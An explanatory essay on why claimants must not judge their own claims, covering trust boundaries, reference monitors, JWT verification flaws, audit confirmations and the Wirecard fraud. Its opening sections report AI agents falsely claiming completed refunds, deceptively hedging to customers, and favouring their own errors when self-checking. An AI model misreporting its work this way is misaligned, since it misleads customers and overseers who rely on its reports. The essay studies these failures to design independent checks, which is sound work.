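# Why a component must not be the only judge of its own claims, and how trust boundaries enforce this

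## The principle and its terms

Whoever makes a claim should not be the only judge of whether it is true. Accountants, auditors and computer security engineers have long built systems around this rule, under names such as separation of duties and dual control. It applies to people, companies and programs, including AI agents, which are AI models that take actions through tools such as a booking system or an email account. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (Advani, 2026) gives an example in which an airline's AI customer-service agent tells a customer that it has updated the reservation and refunded $686 to the customer's card, but the airline's database has no record of this. Advani calls this a "false success", a mismatch between an agent's claim of completion and the actual state of the system. The error is likely to go unnoticed for a while, because the customer thinks the matter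 is settled and stops asking, and airline staff who review only the chat will see a conversation that ended well.

### Who claims, who checks and who relies

In this example the agent is the claimant, the party that asserts something about itself, its work or the world. The customer is the relying party, who acts on the claim (here by no longer pursuing the refund) and suffers if it is false. A verifier tests the claim against evidence and gives a verdict. The airline's verifier could be a short program that looks for the refund in the database. The evidence is what the verifier reads, here a database entry or the lack of one.

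The agent's own message is poor evidence that a refund exists, because the agent can write the same message when there is no refund. Anthropic's guide to testing agents, *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, distinguishes the transcript, which is the complete record of what an agent wrote and did during a run, from the outcome, which is the final state of the environment. Its sample test for a refund task has one grader for the agent's manner and another that checks whether the refund's status is "processed".

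These roles follow the Claimant Model, a framework that Google engineers developed for designing public logs. Transparency.dev's *How to design a verifiable system* defines a claim as something that a party trusts to be true in order to take a particular action. A fuller description is *Claimant Model*, in the documentation for Trillian, an open-source program for running such logs. It calls the relying party the "believer" and adds an arbiter, who responds to false claims that a verifier finds, for instance by telling believers to stop trusting the claimant. The model describes roles rather than actors, so one company or program may hold several roles at once, and a claimant may be its own verifier.

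The model requires claims to be falsifiable. "I have refunded your card" meets that requirement, but agents can also say things that no record could contradict at the time. *Knowledge-Verified Emergent Deception in LLM Agents Under Conflicting Incentives* (2026), a study of how agents treat customers, includes a case in which OpenAI's GPT-5.5 declined to say that a refund had gone through. It then told the customer that the refund "should" follow once someone corrected an eligibility flag, although the system had twice reported that the order was not eligible for return. The study classes this as deception, even though a database lookup would not have contradicted the statement.

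Many claims also have several parts, and each part may need a different verifier. Google TrustFabric's *A guide to applying the Claimant Model* uses the example of an invented phone maker, PhoneCo, that publishes a signed description of every software update. With each description, PhoneCo claims that the update has a particular cryptographic hash (a short fingerprint of the file), that no other update has the same version number, and that the software works and contains no known route for an attack. Only PhoneCo can say with authority which hashes belong to genuine releases, but anyone can look for duplicate version numbers. For the last part, an outside security company looks for malware.

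### What the principle requires

A relying party should not treat a claim as established until the claim has passed at least one check whose procedure and evidence the claimant does not control. Systems usually keep that check out of the claimant's control with a trust boundary, a line across which nothing is believed until it has been checked.

The principle forbids concluding that a claim is true just because the claimant checked it. It still allows self-checks, and claimants should run them. In *Can Terminal Agents Trust Their Own Verification?*, Luo, Wei and colleagues (2026) studied ten agents on command-line tasks and compared the first complete solution in each run with the final one. Accuracy rose by an average of 25.4 percentage points between the two, and the agents almost always tested their work in that interval.

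The principle also concerns who controls the evidence, so adding a second party does not automatically satisfy it. A supervisor who approves the refund after reading the agent's summary is still relying on the agent's evidence.

Independent checks take time and money, and sometimes nobody suitable exists to make them. The legal scholar Adrian Vermeule makes both points in *Contra Nemo Iudex in Sua Causa* against the legal maxim that no one should be judge in their own case. Officials often set their own pay or rule on the limits of their own jurisdiction, and in some disputes every available decision-maker has a stake. These are good reasons not to apply the rule everywhere regardless of the time and expense, but they don't make a self-judged claim any better supported. A relying party who has to act on such a claim should at least know that it is unverified.

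The harm a false claim can do also depends on when the verifier checks it. Under the strategy that Trillian's text calls "trust but verify", the believer acts at once and a verifier examines the claim later. Under "verify before use", the believer waits for the check before acting. Acting first may be reasonable for a small refund by an agent with a good record, but it is a poor choice for a payment that nobody can reverse.

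### Why a self-check is not enough

A component's check of its own claim can fail because it repeats the mistake that produced the claim, because the component benefits from passing, or because whatever compromised the component also compromised the check. Honesty prevents only the second kind of failure, since the other two can happen without any motive to deceive.

A component that checks its own claims can repeat its mistakes. Suppose a refund system answers "request received" and an agent takes this to mean that the money is on its way. When asked to check, the agent reads the same line again and reaches the same conclusion. Checking has an advantage over solving when it is a different and easier task, such as substituting a proposed solution back into an equation, but often it is the same task.

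In *Verification Mirage*, Jin, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tested six AI models that answer questions about medical images. Each model judged wrong answers from all six without knowing which model had produced them. The researchers adjusted for each judge's general leniency and the persuasiveness of each model's errors, and found that every model favoured its own mistakes. The odds of accepting a wrong answer were between 2.3 and 8.5 times higher when the judge had produced it. Hiding the proposed answer and having the model solve the problem again did not reliably fix this. In 79.0% of cases where the original answer was wrong, the new attempt gave the same error or one compatible with it. The models had no incentive to accept or repeat their own mistakes; whatever made them misread an image the first time made them misread it again.

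The older objection to judging one's own claims is that the judge has an interest in the outcome. James Madison made this objection in *Federalist 10*, a 1787 essay arguing for the United States Constitution. He wrote that a personal stake in a case was sure to make a judge biased and might well make the judge corrupt too. Madison put bias before corruption, and the order matters because a biased judge can be sincere.

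The interest behind a claim may also belong to someone other than the party making it. *An Alignment Benchmark for Enterprise Agents on Era by Eon* (2026), a set of test tasks for office agents, includes one in which a company's instructions forbid the agent to tell customers that it has denied a refund and require it to say that the request is with Finance. In fact, the refund policy rules out the refund, and nobody has sent Finance anything. An agent that follows the instructions makes a false claim for the company's convenience, and if the customer asks it to double-check, the same instructions apply to its second answer.

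PhoneCo is the clearest example of shared compromise. Its phones install an update only if it carries PhoneCo's digital signature, which takes a secret key to produce. A thief who steals the key can put a valid signature on a malicious update, and the phones will accept it even though the check is working as designed. PhoneCo could also require every update to appear in a public log, but as Google TrustFabric points out, a thief with the key can publish a fake entry there too. PhoneCo discovers the theft when its security team compares the log with its own list of releases and finds a hash it does not recognise.

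Although that security team works for PhoneCo, relying on it does not breach the principle for this threat, as long as the stolen key gives the thief no power over the team's list. The same team would be a weak safeguard if PhoneCo shipped harmful software on purpose, so that threat requires the outside security company. Calling a verifier "independent" is therefore not very informative unless one also specifies what it is independent of.

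### How much a report is worth

Probability theory gives the principle a quantitative form. How far a report should move a relying party depends on how much more often that report appears when the claim is true than when it is false:

**odds after the report = odds before × P(report if true) / P(report if false)**

Suppose, with invented numbers, that before reading the agent's message the airline puts the chance that the refund went through at 60%, or odds of 1.5 to 1. The agent reports success in 98% of the cases where the refund went through and in 80% of the cases where it didn't. The ratio is 0.98/0.80, or about 1.2, so a report of success raises the odds to about 1.84 to 1, a probability of about 65%. If the airline instead uses an independent check that passes 95% of true claims and 5% of false ones, the ratio is 19, and a pass raises the same 60% to about 97%, or odds of 28.5 to 1.

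Almost all of the difference comes from the denominator, which is how often the report appears when the claim is false. An agent that reported every success, instead of 98% of them, would still leave the airline at about 65%. A repeated mistake, an interest in the verdict and a shared compromise all raise the denominator.

They can do so for the independent check too. Suppose one false claim in ten comes from a fault that also forces the check to pass. The check then passes 14.5% of false claims instead of 5%, and the airline's confidence in a claim that passes is about 91% instead of 97%. Asking the agent whether it is sure helps even less. The airline has to weigh the second answer given the first, and if the agent always repeats itself, the second ratio is exactly 1.

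An agent's admission of failure can be useful evidence even when its claims of success are weak evidence. This agent fails to report success in 2% of its successes and 20% of its failures, so the ratio for an admission of failure is 0.1, which lowers the airline's 60% probability of success to about 13%.

Real self-checks are lopsided in the same way. Luo and colleagues replayed each run in a fresh environment up to the first complete solution and scored that solution with the benchmark's official evaluator. Language models located that point and classified the result of the agent's own check, so the labels may contain some errors. When an agent's check reported a fault, the solution was wrong 92.65% of the time. Passes were much weaker evidence. The agents passed 90.25% of correct solutions but caught only 61.43% of wrong ones, so correct solutions were about 2.3 times as likely to pass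 as wrong ones. That ratio would raise the airline's 60% to about 78%, which is clearly better than a bare report but well short of the invented independent check.

In the study, only 51.52% of the solutions that passed were correct. The averaged rates imply that roughly three in ten first solutions were correct, and a ratio of 2.3 raises odds that low only to about even.

### From bookkeeping to computer security

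Merchants used the principle to control theft long before anyone wrote it down for computers. Anderson (2020), in *Banking and Bookkeeping*, describes how villagers in the ancient Middle East recorded what they stored in a communal warehouse. Clay tokens stood for the goods, and the warehouse keeper sealed them in a clay envelope. When a farmer came to collect, the keeper broke the seal in front of a witness.

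Medieval firms that outgrew the owner's family hired outside managers and needed a way to monitor them. They used double-entry bookkeeping, which records each transaction in two books, as a credit in one and a debit in the other, so that the totals cancel. In all but the smallest firms, a different clerk kept each book. A clerk who invented a payment would put the books out of balance unless a colleague colluded. Banks extended the idea to dual control, which requires two people to authorise a transaction together.

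Computer security took up this principle in the 1970s. Saltzer and Schroeder's *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975) lists "separation of privilege" among its design principles and credits Roger Needham with pointing out its relevance to computers in 1973. A lock that needs two keys is safer than a lock that needs one, because different programs, organisations or people can hold the keys. Once the keys are held separately, "no single accident, deception, or breach of trust is sufficient" to defeat the protection, according to the passage reprinted in Shostack + Friends Blog's *Star Wars and Separation of Privilege* (2005).

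In the proceedings of a 1987 workshop on data integrity, David Clark and David Wilson likewise wrote that separating duties detects errors as well as fraud (Katzke and Ruthberg, eds., *Report of the Invitational Workshop on Integrity Policy in Computer Information Systems*, 1989). One working group there thought that having two people do exactly the same thing, such as typing in the same data, was weaker than having them reach the same result by different processes. The group left the question of what kind of separation works best open for research.

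Computers also made it easy to keep the separation in appearance only. Anderson notes that in some bookkeeping systems the separate ledgers are all views of one database. The clerks see different screens and the books balance, but a technical staff member with physical access and a database editing tool may be able to bypass the controls entirely.

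## How a trust boundary keeps a check out of the claimant's reach

A database editing tool can bypass double-entry controls because it writes straight to the tables, while the clerks' entries have to pass through a program that checks them. A trust boundary requires such a check on all data and commands that cross it, and the receiving side should perform it.

Engineers usually find trust boundaries by drawing a data-flow diagram. It shows outside parties, running programs and data stores, with arrows for the data that moves between them. The engineer adds a dashed line wherever an arrow connects parts that different people control or that have different privileges. In an online shop's diagram, one line separates the customer's browser from the shop's server, because the customer controls the browser and can change anything it sends. Another separates the server from the payment company.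 For every arrow that crosses a line, the engineer asks what harm false data would cause and which check would catch it.

The trust boundary between the shop's database and its staff is easy to forget. If the diagram marks everything inside the company as trusted, an employee who edits a price crosses no boundary, and nobody asks what else that employee could change in the database.

### A price that comes from the browser

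Suppose the shop sells a jacket for $80. Its web page holds the item number, quantity and price, and the browser sends all three to the server with the order. If the server calculates the charge from the submitted price, a customer can buy the jacket for $0.80 by editing the page or writing a small program that sends the order without it. The server has then accepted the buyer's claim about the shop's own catalogue without checking it.

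The server should instead look up each item in its own price table and work out the total, so the browser doesn't need to send a price. The item number and quantity still have to come from the customer, because only the customer knows what they want to buy. The server should check those too, because otherwise an order for one pair of $90 boots and minus one $80 jacket would come to $10.

A script in the web page cannot reliably stop faulty orders, because it runs on the customer's computer and the customer can send an order without running it. Many shops still include one, which is useful for catching typing mistakes before the browser sends the order.

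The shop could also sign its prices. The server would attach to each price a code that only someone with the shop's secret key can compute, and would accept any price that came back with a valid code. The code has to cover the item number as well as the price, or a customer could copy the signed $5 from a page of socks and send it in with the jacket. It also has to cover an expiry date, to stop customers from reusing last year's sale price. A lookup avoids these problems because the customer never holds the evidence for the price.

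### The reference monitor

An operating system has the same problem with the programs its users run. In the early 1970s the US Air Force wanted people with different security clearances to share one computer, and Anderson (1972) reported an expert panel's advice on how to do this in *Computer Security Technology Planning Study*. (This is James P. Anderson, a consultant, not the Anderson who described the clay tokens.) The panel assumed that an attacker would have a legitimate account and could write programs, so a barrier around the whole machine would be useless.

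The panel's advice centred on the reference monitor, a mechanism that compares every attempt to use a file, a program or a device with a list of what the user behind the attempt may do. The list can take the form of a table with a row for each user or program, a column for each thing they might use, and entries such as "read" or "write". The panel set three requirements:

- **The mechanism must be tamperproof.** A program that can alter the mechanism can grant itself anything.
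- **The system must always invoke it.** If designers exempt some group of programs, those programs become part of the security apparatus and have to meet the other two requirements themselves.
- **It must be small enough for people to analyse and test completely.** Otherwise nobody can know that it works correctly in every case.

The usual alternative to complete analysis was to hire a "tiger team" of attackers and repair whatever they found. According to Anderson, every known team had succeeded, but if one had failed, the system's security would still have been unknown. Ordinary use is no better as a test because, as Saltzer and Schroeder point out, normal users do not try improper paths and so do not notice a mistake that opens one. Someone has to read the code line by line, which is practical only if there is little of it.

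Saltzer and Schroeder also describe a simple hardware mechanism that protects itself. A register in the processor holds two numbers, which mark where a program's share of memory starts and how far it extends. Each time the program refers to a memory address, a circuit checks the address against these numbers and blocks access if it falls outside the program's share. The check would be worthless if the program could load its own numbers into the register, so the processor also keeps a single "privileged" bit and allows changes to the register only when the bit is on. An ordinary program can turn the bit on only with an instruction that, in the same step, transfers control to a fixed entry point in the supervisor, the part of the operating system that manages the other programs.

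A register of this kind was not enough to make a whole system secure. Anderson examined a computer that had one and ran the GCOS III operating system. The register confined users' programs to their own memory, but those programs had to call on GCOS III for input and output, and most of GCOS III ran with the memory check suspended, so the check was not always invoked. GCOS III did not qualify as a reference monitor itself, because with its supporting software it had between 200,000 and 300,000 instructions, far too many to analyse completely. It was also not tamperproof, since several teams had already broken into it.

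The size of GCOS III matters because all of it belonged to the trusted computing base, the parts of a system whose failure would break its security. "Trusted" means only that security depends on these parts, whether or not they are trustworthy. The base also includes more than the code that does the checking. The panel worried that compilers, which turn source code into machine instructions, could insert a hidden "trap door". It wanted developers either to certify that compilers had no trap doors or to check their output independently. Whoever maintained the operating system could plant a trap door too.

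For the shop's price lookup, the trusted computing base includes the server program, the operating system and database beneath it, and every employee who can edit the price table. The browser is outside it, and no misbehaviour by the browser can lower a price. What belongs in the base depends on what one is trying to protect. A customer who types in a card number and wants to keep it secret has to trust the browser completely.

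Saltzer and Schroeder generalized the requirement that the check must always run. Under their principle of complete mediation, the system checks every access to every object for authority. They explicitly included startup, recovery from failure, shutdown and maintenance. The bookkeeping system with the editing tool breaks the principle during maintenance, because it checks the clerks but leaves the maintenance route open. To fix this, the company could apply their two-key principle, separation of privilege, by requiring one employee to propose a direct change to the tables and a second to approve it before the database accepts it.

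A reference monitor also depends on correct identification of whoever makes each request. The Air Force panel left proof of identity, physical security, communication lines and faulty hardware outside the concept and expected other measures to deal with them. If a thief logs in with a stolen password, even a perfect monitor will grant the thief the owner's access.

### Constrained data and the Clark–Wilson model

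A reference monitor controls who may write to a ledger but does not check whether the entries are correct, so a clerk with permission to edit it can record a payment that never happened. Clark and Wilson argued in 1987 that computer security had concentrated on the military's need for secrecy and neglected businesses, which worry more about whether their records are right.

- A **constrained data item** is data whose correctness the system has to protect, such as a stock level or a ledger balance.
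- An **unconstrained data item** is anything that has not yet earned that protection, such as an order form that has just arrived from a browser.
- A **transformation procedure** is a program that may change constrained data. It must take the data from one valid state to another, either completely or not at all.
- An **integrity verification procedure** checks that the constrained data is in a valid state at a given moment.

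In the online shop, the order form is unconstrained. A transformation procedure called "record a sale" reads it and either rejects it or turns it into a proper entry, which lowers the stock of jackets by one and adds $80 to the sales ledger. If the power fails after the first change, the system undoes that change when it restarts. An integrity verification procedure can then add up deliveries, subtract sales and compare the result with the recorded stock. That comparison uses only the computer's data, so it would miss a jacket that someone carried out of the back door. *Commercial Security*, a page on Cambridge University's computer science site, notes that a stock list or a set of ledgers has a physical counterpart, so people can count the goods or the money and compare the count with the data.

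Under Clark and Wilson's rules, even a user authorized to change constrained data must do so through a program. Each permission is a triple of a user, a program and the data on which the user may run that program. The military criteria of the time used pairs of a subject and an object. With only a pair, a warehouse clerk permitted to write to the stock file could use any program to do it, including a text editor. A triple would let the clerk run only the "receive a delivery" program on that file.

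The computer can enforce these permissions by itself, but it cannot judge whether "record a sale" is a correct procedure, so a person has to certify that. According to the summary of the model in Katzke and Ruthberg, the rules are meant to keep certification to a minimum because it is much harder to achieve than enforcement. Certification is also where a dishonest insider could do the most damage, so Clark and Wilson do not allow whoever certifies a procedure to execute it. Someone who could do both might approve a version of "record a sale" that sends a few cents of each payment to their own account, and then run it. For the same reason, the programmer of an application may not be one of its users in production, and only a security officer may change the permissions.

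The summary illustrates separation of duties with a purchase in which four different people request the goods, issue the order, receive the delivery and authorise the payment. A buyer who places a fake order with a friend's company then needs someone at the loading dock to say that the goods arrived. The arrangement still fails if those two people collude. It also doesn't protect against an honest mistake by the certifier, because the system will let a faulty procedure corrupt the data once someone has certified it.

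### Letting the claimant pick the check

Websites also use signatures for logins, much as the web shop does for prices. After a customer logs in, the server issues a token, which the browser sends with each later request. In the widely used JSON Web Token format, a token has a header, a payload and a signature. The payload contains claims such as "logged in as admin". The header names the algorithm that produced the signature, for instance HS256, which computes a code from the token's text and a secret key. A server with the same key recomputes the code and compares it with the signature. Anyone can read and alter the payload, but without the key they cannot produce a matching signature.

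Tim McLean reviewed libraries that verify these tokens and found a serious flaw in many of them (chosenplaintext.ca, 2015). The flawed libraries read which algorithm to use from the token's header before verifying the header, so the sender chose how the server would verify the token.

The simplest attack used an algorithm called "none". The format's designers meant it for tokens that were already protected in some other way, and they made it one of two algorithms that every library had to support. An attacker could write "none" in the header, put any claim in the payload and leave the signature empty. Some libraries accepted the result as a valid token with a verified signature, so anyone could log in as an administrator.

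Most libraries then began to reject "none" whenever the server had supplied a key. That stopped the attack, but the sender could still choose the algorithm, and McLean described a second attack that exploited this. Some servers use RSA, signing tokens with a private key and verifying them with a public key, which they can safely give to anybody. An attacker writes "HS256" in the header of a forged token and computes the HS256 code using the text of the public key as the secret. The server passes the token and the public key to the library, as it always does. Because the header specifies "HS256", the library treats the public key as a shared secret, recomputes the code and finds a match. The attacker has to reproduce the key's text exactly, including the line breaks, but does not have to break either algorithm.

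McLean proposed that the server should state the algorithm when it asks a library to verify a token, since it already knows which one it uses. *JSON Web Token Best Current Practices* (Sheffer, Hardt and Jones, 2020) made this a requirement. The document, also known as RFC 8725, is guidance from the Internet Engineering Task Force, which writes the internet's technical standards. Libraries must let the calling program specify which algorithms it accepts and must use no others. Each key must work with exactly one algorithm, and the library must check this when it uses the key. A server that needs several algorithms can give each its own key and let the token name the key. The sender can then choose a key from the server's list but cannot choose how the server uses it. The RFC also requires the server to confirm that the key belongs to the party that supposedly issued the token, since a forger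 who could supply the key could sign anything.

Some developers tried to solve the problem by listing forbidden algorithms. In a draft replacement for RFC 8725, Sheffer, Hardt and Jones (2026) report that some programs rejected "none" but ignored capitalization when they later read the header, so an attacker could get through with "noNE". The draft recommends a list of permitted values instead. Saltzer and Schroeder gave the general reason in 1975, under the name "fail-safe defaults". A mistake in a list of permissions tends to lock out a legitimate user, which people notice quickly, while a mistake in a list of prohibitions tends to let someone in and may go unnoticed.

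Written guidance has not eliminated the flaw. The original standard already told developers not to accept unsigned tokens by default. *JOSE* (Madden, 2026), a draft standard that would deprecate "none", cites a website that lists 17 public reports of software accepting it by mistake. Ten of the vulnerabilities the draft names have official severity scores, and three of those, two from 2021 and one from 2023, are rated critical.

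### Between the check and the use

A correct check can still fail to protect anyone if something changes before the system acts on the result. Programmers call this the gap between time of check and time of use. In the classic case, a program with an administrator's privileges checks that a user may write to a file called "report", then opens "report" to write to it on the user's behalf. Between those steps, the user replaces "report" with a link to the system's password file, so the program overwrites the password file. The program can prevent this by opening the file first and then checking the file it opened, because swapping the name afterwards doesn't change which file it writes to.

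The web shop can make the same mistake. The server totals a basket at $20 and sends the customer to the payment company. While the payment page is open, the customer adds the $80 jacket to the basket in a second window. The $20 payment goes through, and the server ships whatever the basket now contains. To prevent this, the server can copy the basket into a fixed order before it asks for payment, and ship only that order. Sometimes the check and the use have to be a single step. If two orders arrive together, the server can count the same $50 on a gift card toward both, unless it checks the balance and deducts from it in one operation that no other order can interrupt.

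Saltzer and Schroeder advised designers to be sceptical of proposals to save time by remembering the result of an authority check, because the system has to update every remembered result when the authority changes. A login token is one such remembered result. If a company dismisses an administrator at 10:05 and their token is valid until 11:00, the signature will still verify at 10:30. A shorter token lifetime reduces this delay. Looking the person up on every request removes most of it, but gives up much of the convenience of having a token. Even immediate changes can cause problems. Saltzer and Schroeder note that if an owner withdraws access to a file while someone is using it, letting the user finish may expose sensitive data, but cutting them off may badly disrupt their work.

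A similar gap can open without any delay if the checking program and the acting program read the same data differently. The 2026 draft by Sheffer and colleagues describes a case that arises because some libraries accept signed data in two formats. An application verifies a token in one format, then extracts the claims as if the token were in the other. An attacker can construct a token with a valid signature whose extracted claims are forged.

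### Four things a claimant must not control

These cases suggest four things to keep out of a claimant's control. This is a working list, not a published standard, and it could reasonably be divided differently.

| What the claimant must not control | How a claimant can exploit it | How to take control back |
|---|---|---|
| Which check is run | A forger writes "none" in a token's header | The server fixes the algorithm in advance |
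| The evidence the check reads | A buyer submits a false price | The server reads its own price table |
| The place where the check runs | A buyer skips the script in the web page | The server runs the check itself |
| What is done with the verdict | A buyer opens the "payment received" page without paying | The payment company reports directly to the server |

The payment example shows why the verdict needs its own protection. After a card payment, the payment company often sends the customer's browser back to a confirmation page on the shop's site. The company has properly checked the payment on its own computers, using evidence the customer cannot alter. But if the shop treats a visit to that page as proof of payment, a customer can type in the page's address and get the jacket free. A user can also misuse a verdict by swapping a file after the check, so that the program applies a "yes"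 to something it never examined.

A claimant who controls any one of the four may be able to get a false claim accepted, even if the other three are secure. Claimants can still safely have some influence, as long as every option open to them leads to a check that the relying party would have accepted anyway. For example, the customer chooses the jacket, and the sender of a token may name one of the server's keys. Controlling all four doesn't guarantee that the check is any good, because the verifier can still have a bug, which is why the Air Force panel wanted the mechanism to be small.

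The airline from the refund example could use the list to test its own lookup program. The airline writes the program, runs it on a machine the agent cannot reach, and sends the result straight to the staff who handle complaints. But the agent may still be able to influence the evidence the program uses. If the program takes the booking number from the agent's message, it may find a genuine refund on somebody else's booking, so it should take the number from the customer's case file. If the agent can write to the refunds table, it can enter "processed" there without any money moving. The airline would then need a record the agent cannot write to, such as the payment company's.

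## Auditors, outside evidence and who pays for it

The airline in the refund example needed a record that its agent could not write to. Financial auditors look for such records every year, because a company's own managers prepare the accounts that investors and lenders rely on. In the United States, the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) sets the rules for auditing listed companies. Its standard on audit evidence, *AS 1105*, sets out the kinds of claim, or "assertions", that managers make when they present accounts. They assert that the assets exist and the recorded transactions took place, that nothing is missing, and that the amounts are appropriate. They also assert that the company holds the rights and owes the debts it lists, and that the accounts describe everything properly.

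### Occurrence and completeness

Occurrence means that every recorded transaction happened, and completeness means that the accounts include every transaction they should. An auditor can establish one without the other, because an invented sale and a missing sale leave traces in different places.

Suppose the online shop's ledger lists 10,000 sales for the year. To test occurrence, an auditor picks entries from the ledger and looks for the delivery and the payment behind each one. If the shop invented a sale, neither should turn up. This test cannot find a sale that the shop left out, because no sample of ledger entries will contain it. To test completeness, the auditor has to start outside the ledger, for instance by picking parcels from the courier's records and looking for each one in the ledger. Under the standard, the relevance of evidence depends partly on whether the auditor designed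 the test to catch overstatement or understatement.

A company seeking investors may invent sales and leave out debts, while one avoiding tax may leave out sales. Omissions are often harder to detect than invented entries, because the auditor needs a list that the company has not removed anything from. If the shop deletes the parcels it sold off the books before handing over the courier's records, every remaining parcel will match its accounts. An AI agent's log has the same problem, since every action in it may be real while another is missing.

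### Why outside evidence ranks higher

The PCAOB ranks evidence by where it comes from and how it reaches the auditor. Evidence from a knowledgeable source outside the company is generally more reliable than evidence from inside the company alone. Evidence the auditor obtains directly is better than evidence that arrives through someone else, and originals are better than copies. Questioning the company's staff is not enough on its own to support a conclusion. An auditor also can't make up for poor evidence by collecting more of the same kind. For example, fifty invoices printed by the company are hardly better proof that its customers exist than five.

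The odds formula explains the ranking. A company that has invented a bank balance can print a matching statement with almost no effort, so such a statement appears nearly as often when the balance is false as when it is true. A bank with no such account would normally deny having one.

If a bank statement reaches the auditor through the company, the company could have changed it. The PCAOB (2025) added a paragraph to the standard that covers such documents in electronic form, for financial years beginning on or after December 15, 2025. The auditor should find out where the company got the document and what it did with it, then test either the document for changes or the company's controls over it. Auditors don't have to be experts at spotting forgeries, which is a good reason to ask the bank instead.

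### How a confirmation works

The formal way to ask the bank is a confirmation, a written request to which the bank replies in writing. The PCAOB's *AS 2310*, which applies to financial years ending on or after June 15, 2025, sets out the procedure:

1. The auditor selects the balances to confirm. If the company did this, it could leave out the false one.
2. The auditor identifies someone who knows the answer and checks that the address is right. The auditor should also consider any sign that this person has a motive to reply falsely.
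3. The auditor writes the request. It can state the balance and ask whether the bank agrees, or leave a blank for the bank to fill in. A blank may produce better evidence, since nobody can complete it by simply agreeing, but fewer recipients reply.
4. The auditor sends the request directly to the bank and receives the reply directly. If the bank replies to the company by mistake, the auditor asks it to send the reply again. A reply that never arrives directly counts as no reply, and so does one that the bank gives only by telephone.
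5. The auditor looks for signs that someone has intercepted or altered the exchange, such as an unexpected return address, a missing signature or no trace of the original request.
6. The auditor compares the bank's figure with the company's and investigates any difference. If no reliable reply arrives, the auditor turns to other evidence, for instance by viewing the account on the bank's own secure website.

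The company's internal auditors may help with other parts of this process, but they may not select the items, send the requests or receive the replies. An electronic service may carry the messages, unless the company can override the service's controls, perhaps because it owns part of the service.

A cheaper kind of request asks for a reply only if the recipient disagrees. The PCAOB does not accept these requests as sufficient on their own. Silence may mean that the recipient agrees or that nobody opened the letter.

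Confirming a stated balance mainly tests whether the money exists. The auditor can also test completeness by asking the bank about loans and guarantees that the company may have left out of its accounts.

### Wirecard's missing €1.9 billion

Wirecard was a German company that processed card payments. Most of its operating profit came from business with three partner firms, which handled payments for customers that Wirecard had referred to them. According to Wirecard's books, the partners paid much of what they owed Wirecard into escrow accounts, where a trustee held the money as security against losses the partners might suffer. Wirecard counted this money among its own assets.

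After the *Financial Times* questioned whether this business was real, Wirecard's supervisory board hired the accounting firm KPMG in October 2019 to investigate. KPMG's *Report Concerning the Independent Special Investigation* (2020) states that KPMG received confirmations from the trustee, but no bank statements, for about €1 billion of payments into escrow between 2016 and 2018. Wirecard explained that the trustee had ended the relationship and no longer answered its inquiries.

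Auditors value evidence from outside parties, but the trustee's letters were secondhand, because the money was supposed to be in a bank and the trustee could only report what the bank held. KPMG also received no evidence that Wirecard had assessed the trustee's reliability or conflicts of interest before appointing it. A trustee who is part of a fraud, or a forger with the trustee's letterhead, will confirm a balance whether or not it exists.

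EY, which audited Wirecard's accounts, also relied on documents. Wirecard said in 2019 that the balances had moved to the Philippines, and EY said it had seen statements from accounts there, according to Fortune (2020). By March 2020 there were also letters addressed to EY, apparently from two banks, naming Wirecard companies as the beneficiaries of the money. KPMG wanted confirmation directly from the offices at each bank that normally answer such inquiries. Because of the pandemic, it had not obtained this when it reported in April, and it declined to say whether the letters were reliable.

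KPMG concluded that it could not say whether the partner revenues for 2016 to 2018 existed. The next day, Wirecard (2020) announced that the investigation had found no incriminating evidence of balance sheet forgery. This offered little reassurance, because KPMG had never received the bank records that could have exposed a forgery.

Direct contact with the banks settled the matter in June. Inquirer's *BPI, BDO decry fabricated docs on Wirecard claims* (2020) reports that EY asked the Bank of the Philippine Islands (BPI) to investigate documents that showed more than €800 million there. Philstar (2020) reports that BPI and the second bank, BDO Unibank, told EY they could not match the account numbers to any account, and that both publicly denied having Wirecard as a client. OCBC, a bank in Singapore, later said that neither Wirecard nor its Singapore trustee had ever had an escrow account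 there. On June 22, Wirecard acknowledged in its *Statement of the Management Board about the current situation of the Company* (2020) that the €1.9 billion probably did not exist. The company became insolvent that month.

The Irish Times' *Wirecard's former top accountant admits forging documents* (2022) reports, citing people familiar with the case, that Wirecard's former head of accounting admitted forging documents that KPMG had requested. He denied any part in the wider fraud. EY blamed "an elaborate and sophisticated fraud" with participants around the world. The current American rules on confirmation did not govern these audits. A skilled forgery can deceive a careful auditor, but asking the bank directly works as well against a skilled forgery as against a clumsy one.

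A confirmation request has to reach the right person at the bank. Philippine investigators alleged that a local lawyer and others had falsified bank certificates and gained illegal access to BPI's database, according to Inquirer's *Ex-DOTr exec, others face raps in Wirecard scam*. They also described an arrangement with a woman who said she was an employee of a BDO branch. An accomplice at a real bank could return a false confirmation, which is why KPMG insisted on the offices responsible.

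### An experiment with auditors' pay

Auditors also need a reason to ask such questions. Companies usually choose and pay their own auditors, and an auditor who reports bad news may lose the client. In *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) tested a different arrangement with the pollution regulator of the Indian state of Gujarat.

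Since 1996, Gujarat had required plants with a high potential to pollute to submit a yearly audit of their emissions. The plants in the study hired and paid private firms for these audits. The regulator could decertify an auditor for false reports, and no firm could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row. Even so, plants reported paying an average of about 24,000 rupees per audit, while a proper audit cost roughly 40,000 at a textile plant, the most common kind in the study. The researchers inferred from this gap that auditors often skipped measurements.

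The experiment covered 473 plants in two industrial regions over 2009 and 2010. The researchers left about half of them, selected at random, under the old system and made four changes for the rest:

- They assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to accept that auditor.
- They paid the auditor from a central pool. In the first year the fee was a flat 45,000 rupees (about $900), enough to cover the average cost of the work and leave a modest margin.
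- They sent staff from independent engineering colleges to repeat a random 20% of the auditors' readings. Auditors knew the odds of such a "back-check", but the visits themselves were unannounced. Half took place within ten days of the audit.
- In the second year they tied pay to accuracy, as measured by the back-checks. The most accurate half of auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000.

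Late in the second year, the researchers also ran back-checks at plants under the old system to measure how often auditors there had misreported. Auditors reported that 93% of these plants met the legal limit for airborne particles, but the back-checks found 59% above it. About 73% of the auditors' particle readings fell between 75% and 100% of the limit, compared with 19% of the back-check readings. Across all pollutants, about 29% of audit readings falsely showed compliance.

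Under the new system, that rate fell by 23 percentage points, or about 80%. Some misreporting remained. For particles, 39% of the auditors' readings still fell just below the limit, compared with 14% in the back-checks.

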